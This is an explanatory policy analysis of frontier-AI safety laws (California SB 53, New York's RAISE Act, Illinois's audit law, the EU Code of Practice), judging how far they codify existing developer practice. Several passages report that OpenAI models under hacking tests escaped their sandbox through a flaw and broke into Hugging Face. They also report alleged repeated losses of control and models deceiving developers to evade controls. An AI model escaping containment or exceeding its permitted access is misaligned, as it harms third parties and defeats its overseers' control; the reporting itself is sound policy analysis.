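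Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, endorsed California's bill three weeks before the governor signed it. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. *What is California's AI safety law?*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, is slightly more cautious, describing much of the law as codifying what major companies "already claim to follow".

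Developers' claims that they already do what the law requires are not proof that their safety practices are adequate. Automatic emergency braking was already common when NHTSA required it, but few existing systems met the new standard. Similarly, a developer may have a weak safety framework, or a strong one that it doesn't follow. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill, since a law that matches its practices costs it little and binds its competitors.

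### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template.

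Under that template, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Brookings estimates that California's law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

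The laws cover catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The laws don't cover ordinary harms such as bad medical advice or discrimination.

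A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards it then applies;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- its response to safety incidents;
- the risks of using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

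The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The laws set few standards for the quality of the disclosures they require. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the approach "very light-touch" and explains that the bill prescribes no standards for the disclosures. Suppose a company writes that it considers a model dangerous only if the model can design a new pathogen without any human help, and that its own staff will test for this once before release. California has no minimum standard for judging whether that threshold is too high. But the company must comply with its own framework, so it would break the law if it skipped the test.

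New York's wording is a little stronger. A developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. A vague framework could therefore satisfy California but be found inadequate in New York, depending on how the office uses that power.

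Illinois goes furthest by requiring an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the California or New York laws. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit and the duty to publish a framework begin a year later. From 2027, large developers must also file a statement identifying their main owners and contacts.

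### What the European Code adds

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

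The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the EU AI Act's obligations. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory must consider four risks for every covered model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and it may not release a model that fails its own criteria.

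The signatory chooses those criteria, so the Code also leaves much of the substance to the developer. But a signatory cannot ignore any of the four risks, and it must submit its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. In the American states, officials mostly see the same redacted framework as the public.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

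In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched frameworks, model cards and other public documents from over a dozen companies for precedents for each measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

This only partly supports the view that the Code codifies existing practice, because five out of more than a dozen is less than half, and the remaining measures had fewer precedents. A passage can also be relevant to a measure without satisfying it, and Stelling and colleagues do not treat their matches as evidence of legal compliance. They counted what companies had published but did not test whether the companies followed it, and a company may fail to keep a published commitment.

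The Code also changed after the comparison with company documents. The drafters condensed sixteen safety and security commitments into ten. The third draft set a minimum level of protection for model weights, based on a scale from the research organization RAND. The final version instead requires each signatory to define which attackers it will defend against, and these must include insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. Some of the gap between the draft and industry practice therefore closed because the drafters changed the requirements, as NHTSA did with its ejection mitigation rule.

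### The duties compared with earlier practice

| Duty | Practice before the laws | State laws | European Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Twelve companies had published one | Publish one on ten subjects and comply with it | Write one, comply with it and give it to the AI Office |
| Risk assessment before release | Substantial at three leading developers, weak elsewhere | Summarize the assessments that the framework calls for | Assess four named risks |
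| Model report | Usual for major models, sometimes late or missing | Publish by the release date | Send to the AI Office, normally by the release date |
| Incident reporting | No common deadline for telling a government | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Internal policies, mostly unpublished | Protection and an anonymous channel in California and Illinois | No retaliation; staff must know the policy |
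| Security of model weights | Companies disclosed little | Describe practices | Set a security goal and meet it |
| Outside evaluation | Common at the leaders, on their own terms | Describe the approach and disclose the extent | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Audit of compliance | Promised by Anthropic, not an industry practice | Yearly in Illinois from 2028 | No general audit; the AI Office supervises |

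The laws match earlier practice most closely in the first and third rows. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise frameworks by February 2025, and the number of signatories later grew to 20.

Like the carmakers' commitment on automatic braking in 2016, this promise was unenforceable, and companies kept it unevenly. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks around the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and did not publish a final version until August 2025. Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu had signed but published nothing by the deadline.

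Existing frameworks also differ widely in quality. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. For example, companies generally failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate. Low scores partly reflect how young the field is, since nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to develop such numbers.

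In the same evaluation, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 percent. A law that required only what some developer had already put in writing could therefore raise every developer's score by at least 17 points. Such a law would still codify existing practice, but it would demand more than any of the three states' laws do.

### Assessing and reporting on a model

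Many developers do less testing than their frameworks might suggest. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favors strict AI regulation, has a panel of experts grade companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, but xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek did not.

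The state laws would not necessarily make companies that do little testing do more. A large developer must summarize the assessments it conducts "pursuant to" its framework, along with their results. If the framework calls for few tests, the summary can be short. Readers could at least compare companies' summaries and more easily see the differences in testing. The European Code requires an assessment of each of the four risks, so it demands noticeably more from companies that do little testing.

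Model reports had clearer precedents. When companies release a major model, they commonly publish a system card or model card describing its abilities, limits and test results. California built its rule around this practice. A developer can comply by including the required information in a system card, so leading developers don't have to write a second document.

The deadline is the stricter part, because developers must publish the report before or when they release the model. Several companies would have had trouble meeting it in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

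The law might not have covered all three. It excludes releases made primarily to develop or evaluate the model, and Google had labeled its March release experimental. A model based on an earlier one requires a new report only if the modification is substantial, and the developer's own framework explains how the company decides what counts as substantial. Companies therefore still have some room to avoid a report.

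Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also publish a report, but it only has to include basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Illinois also wants large developers' risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make them easier to compare and costs almost nothing.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This duty had little precedent, because companies published reports when they sold a model, and the public usually learned nothing about models used only by their own engineers. The Assembly committee notes that an earlier version of California's bill would have made these assessments public, while the final law keeps the summaries confidential. A California developer can set a different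 reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but in New York and Illinois, officials must agree to the new schedule.

### Telling the government about incidents

Before these laws, developers chose when to disclose an incident and whom to tell. OpenAI and Anthropic published reports on people who misused their models, but nobody could hold them to a deadline. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Carmakers, by comparison, have five working days to report a safety defect.

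New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A company therefore can't gain time by prolonging its investigation. Reporting this quickly requires staff who can recognize an incident and decide within three days whether it meets the legal definition, which is probably new work even for the leading developers.

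The definition is narrow, however. It covers:

- theft of model weights or tampering with them, if someone dies or suffers injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If someone stole a leading model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with the model, the developer would not have to report the theft under any of the three laws. The European Code would require a report within five days. According to the Assembly committee, California's legislature considered a broader definition but limited several categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The statute is also inconsistent, since its whistleblower chapter uses the same term but also includes thefts that damage property.

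Unusually, the fourth item requires no injury. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, so companies don't have to report ordinary safety research. Developers have described deceptive behavior in system cards, but reporting every case that meets a legal test is harder than choosing an interesting example to publish. What gets reported depends largely on how developers interpret "materially increased", because they decide first whether an incident is reportable.

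### Protecting employees who report problems

The whistleblower protections in frontier AI laws go beyond what at least one leading developer was doing shortly before the laws passed. In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice, and by July 2025 it was the only one of the seven companies in the *AI Safety Index* that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

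California and Illinois forbid developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and managers who can deal with the problem. California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct, so its new law mainly adds protection for those who report a danger when the company isn't breaking any law. This matters because so little in the field is illegal.

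Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on it, and inform directors and officers every quarter. Anthropic already had part of this in place, because in 2024 it had promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its framework. But the special protection for people who make reports covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on general employment law. Contractors were among the groups the legislature removed from the protection, according to the Assembly committee.

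New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, though the state's labor law may still protect employees. The three states clearly differ on this duty. New York's act requires faster incident reporting than California's but gives employees weaker protection.

### Security and outside evaluation

Companies disclosed less about the security of model weights than about almost anything else. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their 2023 promises to the Biden administration, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was slightly over 50 percent. On the promise to secure model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

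These scores probably underestimate actual security, because sensible companies don't publish the details of their defenses, but they show how little an outsider could verify. The state laws will not help outsiders much, since they require only a description of a company's practices and let the company redact whatever would weaken its cybersecurity. The European Code requires a company to meet the goal it sets and gives the AI Office access to the unredacted framework.

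Leading developers already let outsiders evaluate their models. From 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government institutes in the United States and Britain access to some models before release, and both worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The companies decided which models to share, for how long, and how much access to give.

The state laws leave those choices with the companies. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and its model report must disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The Assembly committee reads the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, so a developer could apparently answer that no outsider took part. It would have to disclose that publicly with each model release, which may embarrass some companies into inviting evaluators.

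The European Code makes outside evaluation the default. A signatory can skip it if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could apply often, because few organizations can test a frontier model and most of them are small.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the duties on frameworks, model reports and related disclosures. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and does not evaluate the model, so a careless company can still get a clean audit if its framework commits it to little.

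To keep the auditor independent, the act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and be signed by the lead auditor. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

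Illinois's audit requirement had almost no precedent in what developers already did. In October 2024 Anthropic promised to commission a review about once a year of whether it was following the procedures in its safety policy, and it acknowledged that nobody had done this for such a policy before. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other states' laws. California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

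The audit requirement is new to AI developers, but the basic method exists because accountants audit the internal controls of large companies every year. In this respect the audit resembles stability control for truck tractors, which was available but which most buyers had not chosen. Auditors lack an agreed standard for frontier AI. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those do not explain how to judge whether a company has properly tested a model for dangerous abilities. Two competent auditors might disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied", a kind of dispute that NHTSA's objective tests are meant to prevent.

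California may help to supply the auditors. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), which requires a state agency to set up a process for approving and regulating independent verification organizations that would assess the risks of AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the two laws establish the infrastructure for a voluntary system of review. Companies looking for an auditor before the Illinois deadline could still find the registry useful, and both states may shape the same small profession.

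### Uptake, pass rate and cost

Voluntary uptake of frameworks varies widely with which companies are counted. All five companies that Brookings names as covered by California's law had published a framework before the governor signed it. Among the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, uptake was 60 percent. The higher figure better reflects what the state laws change, since they apply only to very large companies. The lower one is more relevant to Europe, where the threshold covers developers such as Mistral AI.

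Neither figure reflects purely voluntary adoption. Governments had asked for the frameworks at the Seoul summit, the AI Act was already on its way, and California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. Developers could expect some requirement, as carmakers could when they made their 2006 plans for stability control.

Most existing frameworks probably met the state laws' requirements, because a framework mainly has to address each of the ten subjects. Some older ones presumably said too little about internal use or incident response, but a company can fix that by adding a few pages. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its own policy alongside it. It may have done so even if the older policy would have passed, because a company has good reason to promise less in a document that the state can enforce.

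The pass rate was probably lower under the European Code, at least outside the three developers that did substantial testing. Meta's refusal to sign and xAI's partial signature are consistent with this, although both companies also objected to the Code for other reasons. The laws do not always cover the developers furthest behind. DeepSeek and Zhipu did worst of the seven companies in the summer 2025 index, but the American laws apply to them only if they train a model above the compute threshold. Even then, a state law would be difficult to enforce against a company in China.

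Leading developers pay little extra for frameworks and model reports, which they were already writing. The 72-hour deadline, the internal channel and the quarterly summaries cost them more because all three need permanent staff. The Illinois audit is the only duty in the state laws that adds a substantial new expense for every covered company, however good its existing safety practices. But each of these companies has more than $500 million in revenue, and the audit does not require them to make a model less capable or delay its release.

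| Duty | Voluntary uptake among large developers | Pass rate of what existed | Extra cost to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, state laws | Close to 100% | Probably high | Low |
| Model report, state laws | High for major models | High on content, lower on timing | Low |
| Incident report within 72 hours | Close to zero | Little to measure | Moderate |
| Outside evaluation, European Code | Partial | Uncertain | Moderate |
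| Annual compliance audit, Illinois | Close to zero | Little to measure | Highest of the state duties |

These entries are judgments, since no agency has tested frameworks the way NHTSA tests cars. They suggest that the core of the state laws codifies existing practice, while a few additions change what even the leading developers do.

The benefit of the provisions that codify existing practice depends on what developers would have done later without them. Anthropic argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Stability control is a poor guide here because carmakers were adding it year after year, while an AI developer can stop publishing reports with its next model.

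Some evidence suggests that disclosure can shrink. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which university researchers score developers on how much they reveal, reported an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The drop exaggerates any real decline because the researchers changed the questions and added companies with low scores, including xAI at 14. Much of the index also covers training data and other matters outside the state laws. But if voluntary disclosure is flat, it is reasonable to assume that AI developers' practice would stay the same without a law, an assumption that was implausible for stability control. If disclosure is falling, a law that only holds developers to their earlier practice adds more each year.

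## What binds a developer to a safety framework it wrote itself

Every manufacturer that sells light vehicles in the United States has to pass the same stability control test. At 50 miles an hour, a machine steers the car sharply one way and then the other. One second after the steering ends, the car may not be rotating at more than 35 percent of its peak rate. California's SB 53 instead requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so the developer picks its own numbers.

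A contract can bind the company that wrote it, and the company needs the other party's consent to change the terms. A developer can change its safety framework without anyone's consent, so the value of a duty to follow the framework depends largely on how easily the developer can amend it and what happens if the developer violates it.

### Amending a framework

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, according to the text of SB 53 in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. No official has to approve the change or accept the justification, even if the change weakens the framework. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification", so the developer is also the first to judge whether a change needs explaining.

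The 30 days allowed for publishing a revised framework leave another gap. Suppose a framework calls for six weeks of testing before release, and a rival announces a similar model three weeks into the testing. The developer could cut the requirement to three weeks on Monday, release its model on Tuesday and publish the revised framework almost 30 days later. On a literal reading of the law, it would have followed its framework throughout, even though the public could see only the old version until then. A court might well disagree, because the law requires the company to comply with a framework that it publishes. The report due at release must also summarize the company's risk assessments, so an attentive reader might notice the shorter testing.

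A developer can make its own safety framework harder to change. The framework must describe how the company revises it, including any criteria that trigger an update. If a company writes that its board must approve every change after hearing from an outside expert, it breaks the law by skipping that step. A company that wants to stay free to revise its framework will write a looser clause.

A developer must give reasons for changing its framework, as NHTSA must when it weakens a car standard, but no judge reviews the developer's reasons.

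### False statements and fines

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks either. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption does not extend to the duty to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely but wrongly believed it was complying would still be in breach.

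California's SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller developers must obey the ban on false statements, but the act sets no fine for them if they break it.

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large under the act. NHTSA's settlement with Ford over late camera recalls included a $165 million penalty. If three weeks of testing would cost a developer $15 million in lost sales, skipping the tests and paying a single fine would be cheaper. The attorney general might count several violations, but the act contains no rule for counting them. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws probably deter developers more than the fine does.

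### The European rules

The European Code of Practice gives a signatory less control over its own framework. The company must assess at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate, keep it state of the art, and record how and why each version changed. It must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting an update.

A more important constraint is the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, which applies regardless of what a company's framework contains. A developer that weakens its framework and then follows the weaker version has complied with California's law but could still be in breach of the AI Act, because the Commission may conclude that the weaker framework no longer reduces the risks enough. This minimum is vague because the Act does not quantify how much reduction is enough.

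The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company solely for giving a false or incomplete answer to a request for information. Since the answers go to the Commission, outsiders will find it hard to judge how strictly it supervises.

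### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

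The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that could do the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. It does not promise to meet that standard itself, but it does promise ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of its critical development work and an outside review of its risk reports.

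Anthropic also committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. These reports go beyond what SB 53 requires. The policy therefore became more informative but less binding.

Anthropic (2026) justified the change partly by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Its capability thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models were available. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone, since the highest security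 level described by RAND would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards loosely, and it deserves some credit for rejecting that option. However, it acknowledges that when it gave up the pledge, it did not yet face the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals go ahead. Giving up the pledge in the middle of a race would have been harder to defend, but the pledge was meant for exactly that situation.

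The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending Anthropic's new version in a personal capacity, argues that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. A commenter on the post pointed to an earlier description of such policies, which promised to delay AI development "if needed", and found it odd to interpret this as a promise to delay only if others did too. Anthropic did reserve the right to revise its policy, but a promise with that exception is worth much less than the one many people thought it had made.

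SB 53 would not have prevented the change. Anthropic treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. It published both for the voluntary policy anyway. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote, accurately, that the law keeps companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly", though they can still abandon them if they disclose the change.

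The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk still covers the voluntary policy, because it applies wherever a developer makes such statements. The attorney general could also argue that the policy meets SB 53's broad definition of a framework and that a company can't choose which of its two documents is binding. If that argument succeeded, Anthropic would have to follow the policy while it was in force, but could still amend it.

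The European Code comes closer to requiring a pledge to pause, because signatories may not release a model that fails their own risk criteria. Anthropic signed the Code, so it must keep some form of that rule whatever its voluntary policy contains. It can revise the criteria, but the AI Office will see the revision.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

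The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. That makes sense for some risks, such as a model's willingness to give instructions for a weapon. It makes less sense for the risk that OpenAI's own model escapes its control, because a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce that danger. The condition about overall risk could rule out lowering safeguards there, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is also weak protection, because OpenAI only has to be more careful than the least careful developer.

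Under SB 53, OpenAI could apparently use this clause without amending its framework, which already permits the adjustment. In that case, the law's duty to publish a justification might not apply. But OpenAI would have to meet the clause's conditions, including the public announcement, because they are part of the framework it must follow. A carmaker, by contrast, must install stability control even if a competitor is illegally selling cars without it.

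### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer that writes its own safety framework can also dispute what the framework requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI treated it as the first of its models to have "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the framework required special safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

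OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". In its safety report on the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently over long periods, Fortune reported.

If OpenAI's reading is right, it had no requirement to meet. If the Midas Project's is right, the explanation in the safety report doesn't excuse OpenAI, because the company has to follow the framework as written. OpenAI could have changed the wording beforehand, but it might then have had to publish the revised framework and a justification. The admission that the text was ambiguous makes either reading hard to dismiss. Car standards largely prevent such disputes by using objective tests.

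The Midas Project could not take the allegation to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. California sued OpenAI nine months later over a different event.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack, but California told Mission Local that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

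The attack had not killed or injured anyone. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This is less clear, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Even if the exclusion did not apply, OpenAI would have had to report only if the models had deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

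California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents more broadly, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the grounds as public nuisance, which means endangering the community at large, and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both laws are much older than SB 53 and apply to any business.

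Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised safety while developing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that none of its other incidents was as severe. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

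The older laws offer California stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for a fine, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the evidence OpenAI has to hand over could also give a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial might keep it from the public.

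Other authorities are also using general law. In August several states told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer protection and other laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has opened an investigation of the whole industry.

If ordinary law already punishes misleading promises, SB 53 adds less than one might expect from its penalty clause. Its main addition is to require developers to make safety promises. Under consumer law alone, a developer is safest promising nothing specific. SB 53 removes that option and makes departing from the framework a violation even if nobody was misled.

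### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord calls for an outside audit, which California's SB 53 does not require, but the accord creates no duty to get one. A company that skipped the audit might still face a consumer protection suit if it told the public that one had taken place. The accord most resembles the carmakers' 2016 commitment on automatic braking, which they largely kept. Outsiders could count the cars that had automatic braking, but they can't easily see whether an AI company's internal controls work.

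### What carries over from car standards

| | Who sets the requirement | Who can weaken it | Legal cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control standard | NHTSA, with one test for all | NHTSA, after public comment and subject to court review | Recall and civil penalties |
| SB 53 | The developer, on ten subjects | The developer, with a published justification | Up to $1 million per violation |
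| European Code and AI Act | The developer, within legal limits | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | The White House and the signatories | Any signatory | None under the accord |

Publicity transfers well from car safety rules to frontier AI law. Published frameworks show which developers have lowered their standards, just as recalls show which manufacturers have sold faulty cameras. Anthropic explained the change to its framework at length though no law required it to, so the law matters more for companies that would rather not explain their changes.

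The duty to keep one's word also carries over, but it gives developers a legal incentive to promise less, because doing so leaves them fewer ways to break the law. Carmakers have no such incentive, since their standard is the same whatever they promise. Anthropic's use of two documents is consistent with this incentive, since it calls the more ambitious one voluntary.

The stability control standard sets a minimum that a struggling carmaker cannot change. The state AI laws set no such fixed minimum, so a developer that runs short of money or falls behind a rival can rewrite its framework just when a mandate would add the most.

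In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that the new request might also hold back competitors. OpenAI was already strengthening its own controls after the Hugging Face attack, so the proposed amendment would partly codify what it was doing. But OpenAI could not later remove a legal duty by itself, as it could a promise in its own framework.

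## Whether law can require costly alignment methods that developers have not adopted

When OpenAI asked California for a monitoring duty in August 2026, it was already introducing much of that monitoring itself. The request fits a pessimistic argument about what AI law can do:

1. Legislatures mostly require what the leading developers already do.
2. Leading developers do not adopt alignment methods that cost them noticeable capability, time or money.
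3. The law will therefore not spread such methods.

The state laws support the first premise, since their core requirements were already common practice among large developers. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that some of its internal practices "go beyond current legal requirements". The second premise rests on competition, because a company that accepts a weaker or delayed model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Both premises describe the years up to 2025 fairly well but are harder to reconcile with the events of 2026.

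### Stricter bills in California and New York

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to do much more than they were already doing. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, undergo a yearly outside audit.

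Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that it singled out large, expensive models, although a small model used in a risky setting could be just as dangerous. But he signed SB 53, which also singles out large models, on September 29, 2025, according to Brookings. His veto was therefore probably due more to the duties in SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed, than to his stated reason.

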